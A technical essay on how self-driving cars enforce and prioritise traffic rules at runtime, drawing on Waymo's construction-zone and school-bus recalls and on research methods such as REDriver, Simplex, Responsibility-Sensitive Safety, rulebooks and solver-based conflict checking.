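On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing an adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

According to the report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. Better detection would help with the second fault, where the work-zone rule fails to trigger. It would not be enough to stop a car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, because that car has ranked two rules wrongly. The "and/or" leaves open how many of the seven cars had each fault.

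In the first version of the report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised only general improvements. The amended version lists software that recognises work zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it "may be in a construction zone". Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned work zones and to let remote staff do more if a car enters one.

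Because of the word "may", suspicion is enough to trigger the slowdown. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 84 metres to stop from 65 mph and 40 metres from 45 mph. If the suspicion is wrong, driving 500 metres at 45 mph instead of 65 adds about 8 seconds. A rule could therefore slow the car gently at a confidence of, say, 0.3, but require 0.7 for a lane change or a stop, because either could be dangerous on an open freeway.

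A trigger that fires when the car may be *in* a work zone can come too late to keep it out, because the car may already have passed the cones. The "entering roundabout" trigger has the same problem. Slowing down at that point still reduces the danger to workers, but keeping the car out depends on the other changes, so the same slowdown should also start when a work zone may lie ahead.

### The return to freeways and the November ban

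Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The return to freeways seems to have been gradual. Holt (2026) reported it only on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann (2026) expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

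On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

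The remedy did not eliminate the problem. Without the number of freeway miles driven before and after it, nobody outside the company can tell whether it made such entries rarer. Before reopening the freeways, the department wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timeline for that decision.

The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 was not marked on any map or sign. The recall software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the report describes this improvement only for cars that may be in a construction zone. If the police were slowing traffic on an open stretch of freeway, that condition would not have been met. A rule about police cars should apply whether or not there is a construction zone.

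The incidents also came in groups, with five cars on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three at the same closure in November. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. So if one car detects a possible closure, the whole fleet should be kept off that stretch until a person has checked it, as with flooded streets.

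## Choosing how a fired rule changes the plan

Whoever writes a rule also has to decide how strongly it should interfere with the planner. At the rainy crossing, software could lower the planner's maximum speed, reject any trajectory that passes the pedestrian too fast, or correct the trajectory. It could also give control to a simpler program or stop the car. The stronger measures depend less on the planner to carry out the rule, but they also discard more of its plan.

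| Way of gating | Delay | What it can guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | About 0.1 s | The planner has the new limit | The planner slows too late, or has no such setting |
| Reject a trajectory | One planning cycle per rejection (0.1 s in Apollo) | No trajectory that fails the check reaches the controls | Every trajectory fails the check |
| Repair a trajectory | Up to 12 ms in one set of tests | The new plan scores better on the rule | The car cannot follow the new plan |
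| Hand over to a simpler controller | One check, if that controller is already running | Safety under stated assumptions, if engineers have verified the controller | The switch comes too late |
| Stop or pull over | 3 to 7 s to stop from 50 km/h | The car ends up stationary | The stopping place, or the way there, is dangerous |

### Changing settings and rejecting trajectories

A rule that only changes a setting, such as capping speed at 30 km/h, leaves all other decisions to the planner. The planner still chooses how to slow down, taking into account the cyclist alongside and the van behind. This freedom weakens the guarantee, because the cap sets no deadline for slowing down.

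A runtime monitor can check the planned trajectory and reject it if it breaks the rule. If the planner produces several candidates, the monitor can select the best one that obeys the rule. If it produces only one, it has to plan again, and it may well produce the same trajectory because its inputs have hardly changed. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 1.4 metres during each failed attempt.

While the planner looks for a new trajectory, the car still needs one to follow, usually the last one that passed the monitor's check. That trajectory is safe only if it ends safely, so the monitor should accept a trajectory only if it comes with a stopping manoeuvre that also obeys the rule. If the planner then finds nothing acceptable, the car carries out the stop it already has. This works as long as the predictions used to plan the stop remain correct, but a pedestrian who suddenly starts running can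 invalidate them.

### Repairing a trajectory

Repair saves the planner from having to start again. *REDriver*, which Sun, Poskitt and colleagues built for two versions of Apollo, uses robustness values to decide what to change:

1. It combines the planned trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and the traffic lights, and calculates the robustness value.
2. If the value is below a chosen threshold, it finds the first moment at which this happens.
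3. For each quantity at that moment, such as speed or position, it calculates the gradient, which is how much the robustness value would change for a small change in that quantity.
4. It changes the quantity with the largest gradient among those the car controls. The size of the change is the shortfall in robustness divided by the gradient.
5. If this lowers the robustness value, it halves the change until the value improves.

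In one example, a car is 44 metres from a stop line and the light will be red in 8 seconds. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres short of the line at 6 seconds and 0.75 metres past it at 8 seconds. The robustness value at 6 seconds is 6.15, which is below the threshold of 10, so the software intervenes at that point. The distance to the line has a gradient of 0.5, so the software moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres.

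The repair leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the car's average speed would jump from 1.7 m/s between the fourth and sixth seconds to 8.3 m/s over the next two, and the car would still end up past the line. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and do not model how position and speed depend on each other. Apollo keeps replacing its trajectory and REDriver keeps checking the new ones, so the car never drives a whole repaired plan. But their proof shows only that each repair raises a smoothed version of the robustness value. The car may be unable to follow the repaired plan, and the value may still be below zero.

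They tested the method in simulation on three junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light rules. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100:

| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |

A threshold of 0 often leaves too little time to correct the plan. At 1.0, the software starts changing plans that needed no correction, because many lawful trajectories have a robustness value of exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, it changed 3.6% of trajectories with a threshold of 0.9 and 42.6% with a threshold of 1.0. Anyone using this method has to find by experiment where such a sharp increase occurs, and the threshold may be different for another rule.

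At the T-junction, even the best result could be due to chance. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued a separate stop command, which overrides the trajectory, so the repair had no effect. Giving the stop command priority is sensible because a repair can make a car less cautious. At the other two junctions, Apollo had broken the rules by hesitating at green lights, and the repairs made it drive on. Something should be able to overrule a repair when the junction is not clear.

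Checking and repairing took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and at most 12 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 centimetres in 12 milliseconds. The tests assumed accurate sensor data.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The *Simplex* design pairs a capable but complicated controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complicated controller drives as long as the simple one could still take over safely, and a decision module switches between them. Simplex introduced the idea of runtime enforcement for complex software, according to *REDriver*, and many later systems use it.

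The timing of the switch matters most. Suppose the simple controller at the crossing only brakes in a straight line at 5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car needs 19 metres to stop, plus 1.4 metres if the switch takes a tenth of a second, so the controller must take over at least 21 metres before the crossing. If it takes over at 15 metres, the car reaches the crossing at 27 km/h, even though the controller works exactly as its designers proved it would.

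Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, tested a related design in the CARLA simulator. A neural network normally drives, while a second component rates the risk along the network's planned path, using risk maps based partly on traffic rules. For example, an approaching ambulance takes away the car's right of way, which raises the risk of entering the junction. When the risk exceeds 0.7, the system switches to a planner that repeatedly calculates the lowest-risk path.

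In 160 scenarios with a car or an ambulance running a red light, collisions with vehicles fell from 48 with the neural network alone to 5 with the second planner as a fallback. But the cars also hit trees or fences seven times, which had never happened with the network alone. In these runs, the second planner steered away from the other vehicle more sharply than the car could turn. Total crashes therefore fell from 48 to 12, a 75% reduction, compared with the 89% that Janssen and colleagues report for vehicle collisions. A newer neural network crashed only 8 times without a fallback.

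Their fallback was therefore not the verified controller that Simplex requires. The system also ran slower than real time and took some information, such as which vehicles were ambulances, directly from the simulator. The network's path covers only 12.5 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs 12 metres to stop even at 8 m/s², the hardest braking the second planner could use, so a danger at the end of that path leaves almost no time for the switch.

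### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a rule triggered by distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a formula for the last safe moment to intervene when one car follows another. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They derive RSS from the legal duty to take reasonable care, and they aim for a car that never causes an accident. They cannot promise that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

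Written as an event-triggered rule, the part for following has these elements:

- **Trigger:** the gap to the car ahead falls below the safe distance.
- **Action:** for a set response time, the car may accelerate only up to a set limit. It must then brake at no less than a set rate. If it comes to a stop, it must not start again while the gap is unsafe.
- **Exit event:** the gap is safe again.

The safe distance assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can and that the following car spends its whole response time accelerating:

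*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*).

The following car's speed is *v*, the speed of the car ahead is *u*, the response time is *t*, and the following car's highest acceleration during that time is *a*. After the response time, the following car brakes at *b* or harder, while the car ahead brakes no harder than *B*. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers during the response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. A negative result counts as zero.

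Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The safe distance is

7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m.

If rain reduces the car's own braking to 2.5 m/s², the third term grows to 54.5 metres and the safe distance to 48.3 metres. This assumes the car ahead can still brake as hard as on a dry road. If its braking falls in the same proportion, to 5 m/s², the safe distance is 39.8 metres. Response time matters about as much. On a dry road, increasing it from half a second to one second raises the safe distance from 27.8 to 42.9 metres, so a car that needs extra time to confirm what it has detected must keep a longer gap.

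The RSS rule requires firm braking as soon as it fires, so the planner should normally keep enough distance that the rule rarely fires. An engineer could set the planner's ordinary following distance to 35 metres and have RSS fire only when the gap falls below 27.8 metres.

The safety proof works by induction. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the required response to work, and the car keeps responding until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. No collision can happen during the response, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. When there are several other cars, each nearby car sets its own limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all.

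The main objection is to the proof's assumptions. The proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than *B* or reverses, or if the following car's brakes achieve less than *b*. At 15 m/s, a lead car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 makes the gap 2.8 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that every driver has to make such assumptions. Setting *B* to infinity would treat every car ahead as stationary. The gap in this example would then be 41.9 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

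That answer is fair for the other car, because its brakes can't be inspected from behind, but it is less convincing for the car's own braking, since a regulator's figure for ice helps only if the car can detect that it is on ice.

Another criticism, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS describes motion with equations but does not put its rules into formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly addresses this by formalising RSS in a theorem prover and proving that no collisions occur, though only for motion along the lane.

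Software can enforce RSS on a driving agent without knowing how the agent works. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues replace an AI agent's chosen action with "slower" whenever the gap is below the RSS distance. They caution that this cannot always bring the car back to a safe state, for example if the software checks the road too rarely or another vehicle appears suddenly.

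Their multi-lane version also shows how easily an addition can weaken a proven rule. If the lane to the right is free, the car changes lanes instead of braking. But the rule counts a lane as free whenever there is no vehicle ahead in it, so it could steer the car into a vehicle coming up from behind.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A stopped car can block traffic, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco floods. Pulling over moves the car out of the way, but that movement is also a risk.

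In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, misclassified the impact, and pulled over with the pedestrian beneath it. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites the crash as an example of how one mishandled event can stall a company's whole programme.

Pulling over after a minor bump is a reasonable rule, because the car should clear the lane. In San Francisco, the rule fired on the wrong class of event. Someone who checked only whether the car reached a minimal risk condition could have concluded that the rule worked, because the car did leave traffic and stop.

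The two responses should therefore require different levels of evidence. After any collision, the car should stay where it is unless it has positive evidence that nobody is under it or touching it. Failing to detect a pedestrian is not enough, since cameras and laser sensors on the outside of a car usually cannot cover the space beneath it. If a tracked pedestrian disappears just in front of the bumper, the software should assume that the person is still there. Waiting for a remote operator to check may block a lane for several minutes, but that is much less serious than dragging someone along the road.

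### Rules for planners that are single networks

An end-to-end network may have no speed setting to change. Engineers can still limit the network's commands, check the planned action it outputs, or train the network to follow the rule.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues limit the commands with a guard that sits between an unchanged network and the car's controls. The guard applies five rules, which cover obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. It gets most of its information from outputs the network already produces, such as detected objects and the planned path. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style distance and also reads the radar directly, so it can react to a solid object that the network has not recognised.

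Each rule limits either the steering or the throttle and brake command, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Suppose a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead and the car can brake at 5 m/s². The highest speed from which it can stop in time is √(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 m/s. If the car is travelling at 12 m/s, the guard subtracts 12 from 10 and divides the result, −2 m/s, by a scaling speed, say 5 m/s, to get a limit of −0.4. It would replace a command to accelerate with 40% braking, but would not change a command for 60% braking. When several rules apply, the guard uses the strictest limit.

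The researchers tested the guard in CARLA on 100 short routes with unfamiliar hazards, three times each:

| Share of routes | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

On familiar versions of the same routes, the success rate fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The success rates for the network alone come from a public leaderboard instead of a new run, so small differences like this one may have other causes.

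The guard can make the car brake harder, but it cannot find another path. In one test, the network steered into the oncoming lane, no safe command remained, and the car stopped there. Stopping there avoided a collision in the simulator but could lead to one on a real road.

Other networks can describe their next action, so rules can check it before any command exists. The model in *SafeAuto* takes driving video and recent control values, outputs the next action in words, and then predicts speed and direction. A separate detector looks for traffic lights and signs. The software feeds the model's stated action and the detector's results into a *Markov logic network*, a set of weighted logical rules, and calculates the most probable correct action. If this contradicts the model's stated action, the software adds the correction to the prompt and runs the model again.

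The researchers tested this on two sets of recorded driving, BDD-X and DriveLM. On BDD-X, which has 2,123 test conversations, the share of proposed actions that broke a traffic rule fell from 11.64% to 4.50%. Most of the improvement came from better training and showing the model similar past situations, which together reduced the rate to 5.90%. The rule check accounted for the last 1.4 percentage points. On DriveLM, the rule check reduced violations from 1.03% to 0.75%, a difference of about two of the 685 test conversations.

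Violations remain partly because the model's own suggestion counts as weighted evidence and can override a traffic rule with a lower weight. The rules can also be too lenient. On BDD-X, the red-light rule forbids accelerating, overtaking on the left and yielding, but it doesn't require the car to stop, so a car that drove through a red light at constant speed would comply.

It is also unclear how much correcting a sentence changes the driving. The average error in predicted speed was 0.65 m/s both with and without the rule check, possibly because the check corrected so few answers. Recordings cannot show whether a car told to stop would have stopped.

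The remaining option is to train the network to follow the rules. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues first taught a network to imitate a simulated expert driver. They then had it try four slightly different actions for each image and calculated where each would take the car. They rewarded actions that satisfied rules based on the UK Highway Code, and lowered the reward for violations and for departures from the expert's driving.

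On about 3,600 test images, the share of rule checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. With the best training method, the network always slowed down for pedestrians with priority, which it never did after imitation alone. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%.

The result for ice may be unreliable, because the researchers collected their images in clear and rainy weather. A second vision-language model labelled the road conditions and may have marked wet roads as icy. Its labels also determined which rules applied in both training and testing, so the scores would not show any labelling errors. The network never drove a car in these tests, even in simulation.

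Training a network to follow the rules adds no checking delay on the road, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will follow them there, and written rules are easier to edit and log. It makes more sense to train the network on the rules and keep a separate check for those it still breaks. Following distance is the obvious rule to check, because Dagda and colleagues' network still failed it about one time in ten after training, and RSS already provides a formula for checking it.

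## Resolving conflicts between rules

Two rules can conflict even when each is sensible on its own. Some conflicts are over a single setting, such as when a wet-road rule caps the speed at 80 km/h and a pedestrian rule caps it at 30. Others are between manoeuvres, such as when a car has to stay stopped for a school bus but also clear the way for an ambulance behind it. A rule can also conflict with its own exception, as when a traffic light is red but a police officer waves the car through. A car can choose between speed caps by comparing two numbers, but this does not help it decide whether to stay or move.

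### First come, first served in μDrive

In μDrive, as the dry-weather allowance showed, an active rule blocks any later rule that conflicts with it. Wang and colleagues define a conflict as two rules that contain the same action with different values, such as `max_speed(30)` and `max_speed(40)`. Take these two rules:

```
rule "Wet road"
trigger
  rain_started
then
  max_speed(80)
until
  rain_stopped
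end

rule "Pedestrian at crossing"
trigger
  pedestrian_near_crossing
then
  max_speed(30)
until
  crossing_passed
end
```

Suppose it starts to rain on a country road, and μDrive caps the speed at 80 km/h. The car then detects a pedestrian at a crossing. The wet-road rule already controls the maximum speed, so the pedestrian rule does not start, and the car may pass the crossing at 80 km/h. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 49 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 7 metres from 30 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the car reaches them at about 35 km/h even if it brakes at once.

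If the car instead detects the pedestrian first and rain starts before it passes the crossing, the wet-road rule does not start. The 30 km/h cap ends once the car passes the crossing, and if the software reports "rain started" only once, the car has no wet-road cap for the rest of the trip. If both events occur in the same step, the definition lets μDrive pick either rule first, so the same scene could produce a cap of 30 km/h on one run and 80 km/h on the next.

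Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid dependencies between rules so that people could predict what their rules would do. That is reasonable for a few comfort preferences, but the order in which two hazards appear doesn't indicate which is more dangerous. The policy also contradicts one of their examples, in which a 45 km/h cap set at a speed sign lasts until a later rule overrides it. Under the formal definition, a later rule with a different cap would not start.

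The policy also misses some conflicts. `max_speed(50)` and `min_speed(60)` are different actions, so both rules become active even though no speed satisfies both. `stop` and `launch`, the command that starts a stationary car, can also be active together for the same reason. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting conflicts by checking whether a new rule would affect any setting already in use. This check might catch `stop` and `launch` if they share a setting, but minimum and maximum speed would normally be separate settings.

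In μDrive, commands a passenger gives during the trip take priority over all rules. If a command conflicts with an active rule, μDrive removes the whole rule. For example, if a passenger asks for a maximum of 60 km/h near a crossing, μDrive would cancel the 30 km/h cap and anything else the pedestrian rule did, such as increasing the distance at which the car yields. For safety rules, it would be better to let passengers only tighten limits.

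### Where "the strictest limit wins" works and fails

An obvious alternative is to keep every triggered rule active and use the lowest cap:

cap = min(default limit, caps of all active rules).

If the software recalculates the lowest active speed cap at every step, the order of events no longer matters. In the example, the cap is 80 km/h when the rain starts, 30 at the crossing, 80 again after it, and the default once the rain stops. Adding a rule can lower the cap but never raise it. The same method works for following distances if the software takes the largest one instead.

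Always applying the lowest speed limit does not work for rules that grant permissions. Madeira's dry-weather allowance of 100 km/h would never take effect where the ordinary limit is 90 km/h. A rule that grants a permission has to change the default limit, and other rules can then cap the speed below that new default.

Minimum speeds are harder to reconcile because one rule's minimum can exceed another's maximum. Suppose a motorway rule requires at least 60 km/h, so that lorries do not run into a slow car, and a fog rule allows at most 50 km/h. The permitted speeds lie between the highest minimum and the lowest maximum, so here no speed is permitted. Someone has to decide which rule takes priority. It should normally be the fog rule, because above its maximum the car cannot stop within the distance it can see. The car could then switch on its hazard lights and leave at the next exit.

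It is often unclear what "strictest" means for a manoeuvre. Always applying the lowest speed cap would make a car stop on a railway crossing if a pedestrian rule required a halt, since a halt is a cap of zero. To get the car off the tracks, the software needs a ranking of the rules by importance.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a way to write such priorities down. They developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. A score of 0 means the outcome obeys the rule, and higher scores mean worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of the car and all other road users.

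The score has to distinguish small violations from large ones, because the car may have to break a rule to obey a more important one. In an example from Censi and colleagues, the speed limit is 45 km/h. If any excess scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly does not lower its score by slowing down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the highest excess. With the second measure, four seconds at 50 km/h score 4 × 5 = 20, and a minute at 90 km/h scores 60 × 45 = 2,700. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

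A rulebook also ranks the rules. One rule can have higher priority than another, or the two can have equal rank. They can also be *incomparable*, which means that the author has not decided between them. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. In symbols:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a rule *r*′ > *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

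In one of their examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: continue in the lane | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
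| D: cross it and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest priority, and the rule preferring a short path has the lowest. The rules for staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank between them, and neither outranks the other. Plans B, C and D are all better than A because A violates the top rule. C is better than D because the two differ only in length and C is shorter. B violates the clearance rule and C violates the lane rule, so B and C are incomparable and the planner may choose either.

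A rulebook's author can settle the matter by adding one priority. If staying in the lane outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is B, C, D, A. If clearance outranks the lane, it is C, D, B, A. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had. Adding a new rule is sure to preserve those preferences only if the rule goes at the bottom of the order. A new rule at the top can change the choice between any two trajectories, so it requires much more retesting.

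Many planners instead add up weighted penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for passing a stopped school bus and 10 points a second for holding up another vehicle. If the planner expects to wait more than 100 seconds, driving past the bus has the lower penalty. If a rulebook ranks the bus rule highest, no delay can outweigh it. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that weighting corresponds to giving rules equal rank, so a rulebook's author can use weights for minor rules and strict priorities for important ones.

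Strict priorities let a tiny difference in an important rule outweigh a huge one in a lesser rule. If clearance outranks lane keeping, a car would cross into the next lane to gain one missing centimetre of clearance. The problem gets worse when the scores are predicted risks. One path will nearly always have a slightly lower estimated risk of collision than the others, perhaps 0.0009% instead of 0.0010%, so lower-ranked rules would almost never affect the choice. A practical fix is to score risks and shortfalls below a small tolerance as zero. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) also addresses uncertain outcomes.

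The order of the rules can be controversial. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause. Their car then hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. But under a strict order, it would also accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a slight scrape that would be its own fault. Ideally, they would have national regulations set such priorities, based on public discussion.

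Researchers also disagree about whether one priority order can suit every situation. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) argues that priorities among traffic rules depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* allows different orders for different scenarios, so for an ambulance on duty, making progress may outrank the rules about staying on the correct side of the road. It also swaps the priorities of groups of rules in a default order when this better matches people's judgements of example trajectories.

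A rule author can often get the same result with a fixed order and narrower rules, for example by placing "an ambulance on duty makes progress" above the road rules and "other vehicles make progress" below them. This takes more rules, but anyone can read the whole order in one place. When people's judgements influence the order, it seems wise to exempt the collision rules from swapping.

### Exceptions, and the difference between "must" and "should"

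Drivers know what to do normally and when not to do it, and they rarely think in terms of a complete ranking of rules. Logicians call the normal case a *default*, a conclusion that holds unless an exception applies. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) expresses 35 driving rules as defaults. For example, the car may accelerate when the conditions for accelerating hold, unless it is above the speed limit, the lane ahead is not clear or the light is red. It may move to the left lane to avoid a stationary obstacle, unless that lane is not clear.

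An exception stops the default from applying, so the two rules no longer conflict. The software can also explain its result by listing the default it used and the exceptions it ruled out. Kothawade and colleagues tested the rules on hand-labelled street images from the KITTI dataset. Decisions for city scenes took 0.41 seconds on average and up to 0.87, and the design calls for one decision a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second, so this method suits choosing a manoeuvre better than emergency braking.

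They state that the system will never make a wrong decision if its rules and inputs are correct. Correct inputs are a demanding requirement, because the software assumes an exception does not apply when it has no evidence for it. In one of their printed explanations, the left lane counts as clear because there is no evidence of a car, bicycle or pedestrian in it. If perception misses a motorcycle there, the exception is not triggered and the car changes lanes. As with the dry-weather allowance, it is safer to require positive evidence, in this case that the lane is empty.

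The British Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 of its rules by hand. They left out those that do not concern automated cars, such as the one about tinted glasses, and split others into parts, which gave 313 rules for their software. A car sends the software its beliefs about the scene, its intentions and whether there is an emergency, and receives a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should". For instance, in very poor visibility the car must use its headlights and should use its fog lights.

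The software does not check whether the actions conflict. Collenette and colleagues suggest that a "must" should take priority over a "should", and that the car can choose between two "shoulds". This does not settle conflicts between two "musts". The labels are also a poor measure of danger, because they show only whether a rule is backed by law. A driver "must" switch off fog lights when visibility improves but only "should" keep a two-second gap to the vehicle ahead, yet a car that could follow only one of these rules should keep the gap.

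Collenette and colleagues also found an unwritten hierarchy in the Code. A police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override the general rules. Their software does not represent this hierarchy, so if an officer were directing traffic at a red light, a car would get instructions from both.

### Finding conflicts before driving

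A *solver* is a program that searches for a situation satisfying a set of logical statements, or proves that none exists. An engineer can use one to find conflicts before the rules are in use. Broadly, the search works like this:

1. The engineer translates each rule into logic, including its deadlines.
2. The solver looks for a sequence of events that breaks no rule so far and has just triggered one.
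3. It checks whether every possible continuation breaks some rule. If so, it reports the sequence as an example.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines a *situational conflict* as one in which rules clash only in certain situations. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a tool based on this idea, also checks for redundant rules, rules that can never trigger without a conflict, and rule sets that forbid something desirable or allow something harmful.

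*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a care robot in the home of a person with mild impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the person on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person agrees, and must not call for four minutes otherwise. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call within three minutes of the fall, but may not call until four minutes after it. The same conflict occurs if the alarm sounds at any time in the first two minutes after the fall.

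Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to call before the smoke deadline. This makes the rules consistent, but the robot may still wait up to a minute during a fire. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would let the robot call immediately. A solver can check that both repairs remove the conflict, but a person has to decide which is better.

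The second finding is more worrying. The robot would treat an unconscious person as refusing help, because they cannot agree to it. The solver found this problem because the researchers had specified that calling for help for an unresponsive person must remain possible. The repair applies the ban on calling for help only if the person responds, so the robot also needs a way to detect whether the person is responding.

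Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three or more rules. Suppose a car is behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h in a narrow lane, and three rules apply: stay at least 1.5 metres from cyclists, do not cross the solid centre line, and do not drive below 30 km/h. The car can follow the cyclist slowly, overtake across the line, or squeeze past within the lane, so it can obey any two of these rules but not all three. Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods for finding conflicts. One compares pairs of rules and would miss this conflict, while the other analyses the whole set.

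Even a complete check depends on what people write down:

- **Physics.** The solver can find the conflict at the crossing between gentle braking and a 20-metre stop only if someone includes the braking formula.
- **Perception.** The solver takes each input as true. It cannot tell that a microphone may mishear a refusal.
- **Unlisted harms.** It detects that a rule set allows something harmful only if someone has described that harm.
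- **Behaviour outside the rules.** A habit that a planner has learned from data does not appear in the check unless someone writes it as a rule.

A solver can also report conflicts that never occur in practice, so engineers have to decide which ones matter. They should hesitate to dismiss a conflict just because it has not happened yet.

### School buses: how a courtesy rule overrode a stop

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove past them while the signals were still active.

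Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how two of its cars' rules conflicted. The cars were supposed to wait for a school bus with active signals. They also had features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way, past the school bus.

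The features for priority vehicles already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Waymo does not explain the prediction error. Perhaps the new method more often predicted that a standing bus was about to pull away, which would make a stationary car seem to be in the bus's path.

| Date | Event |
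|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release broadly |
| 22 September | First known incident: a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then continues |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent software update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
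| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

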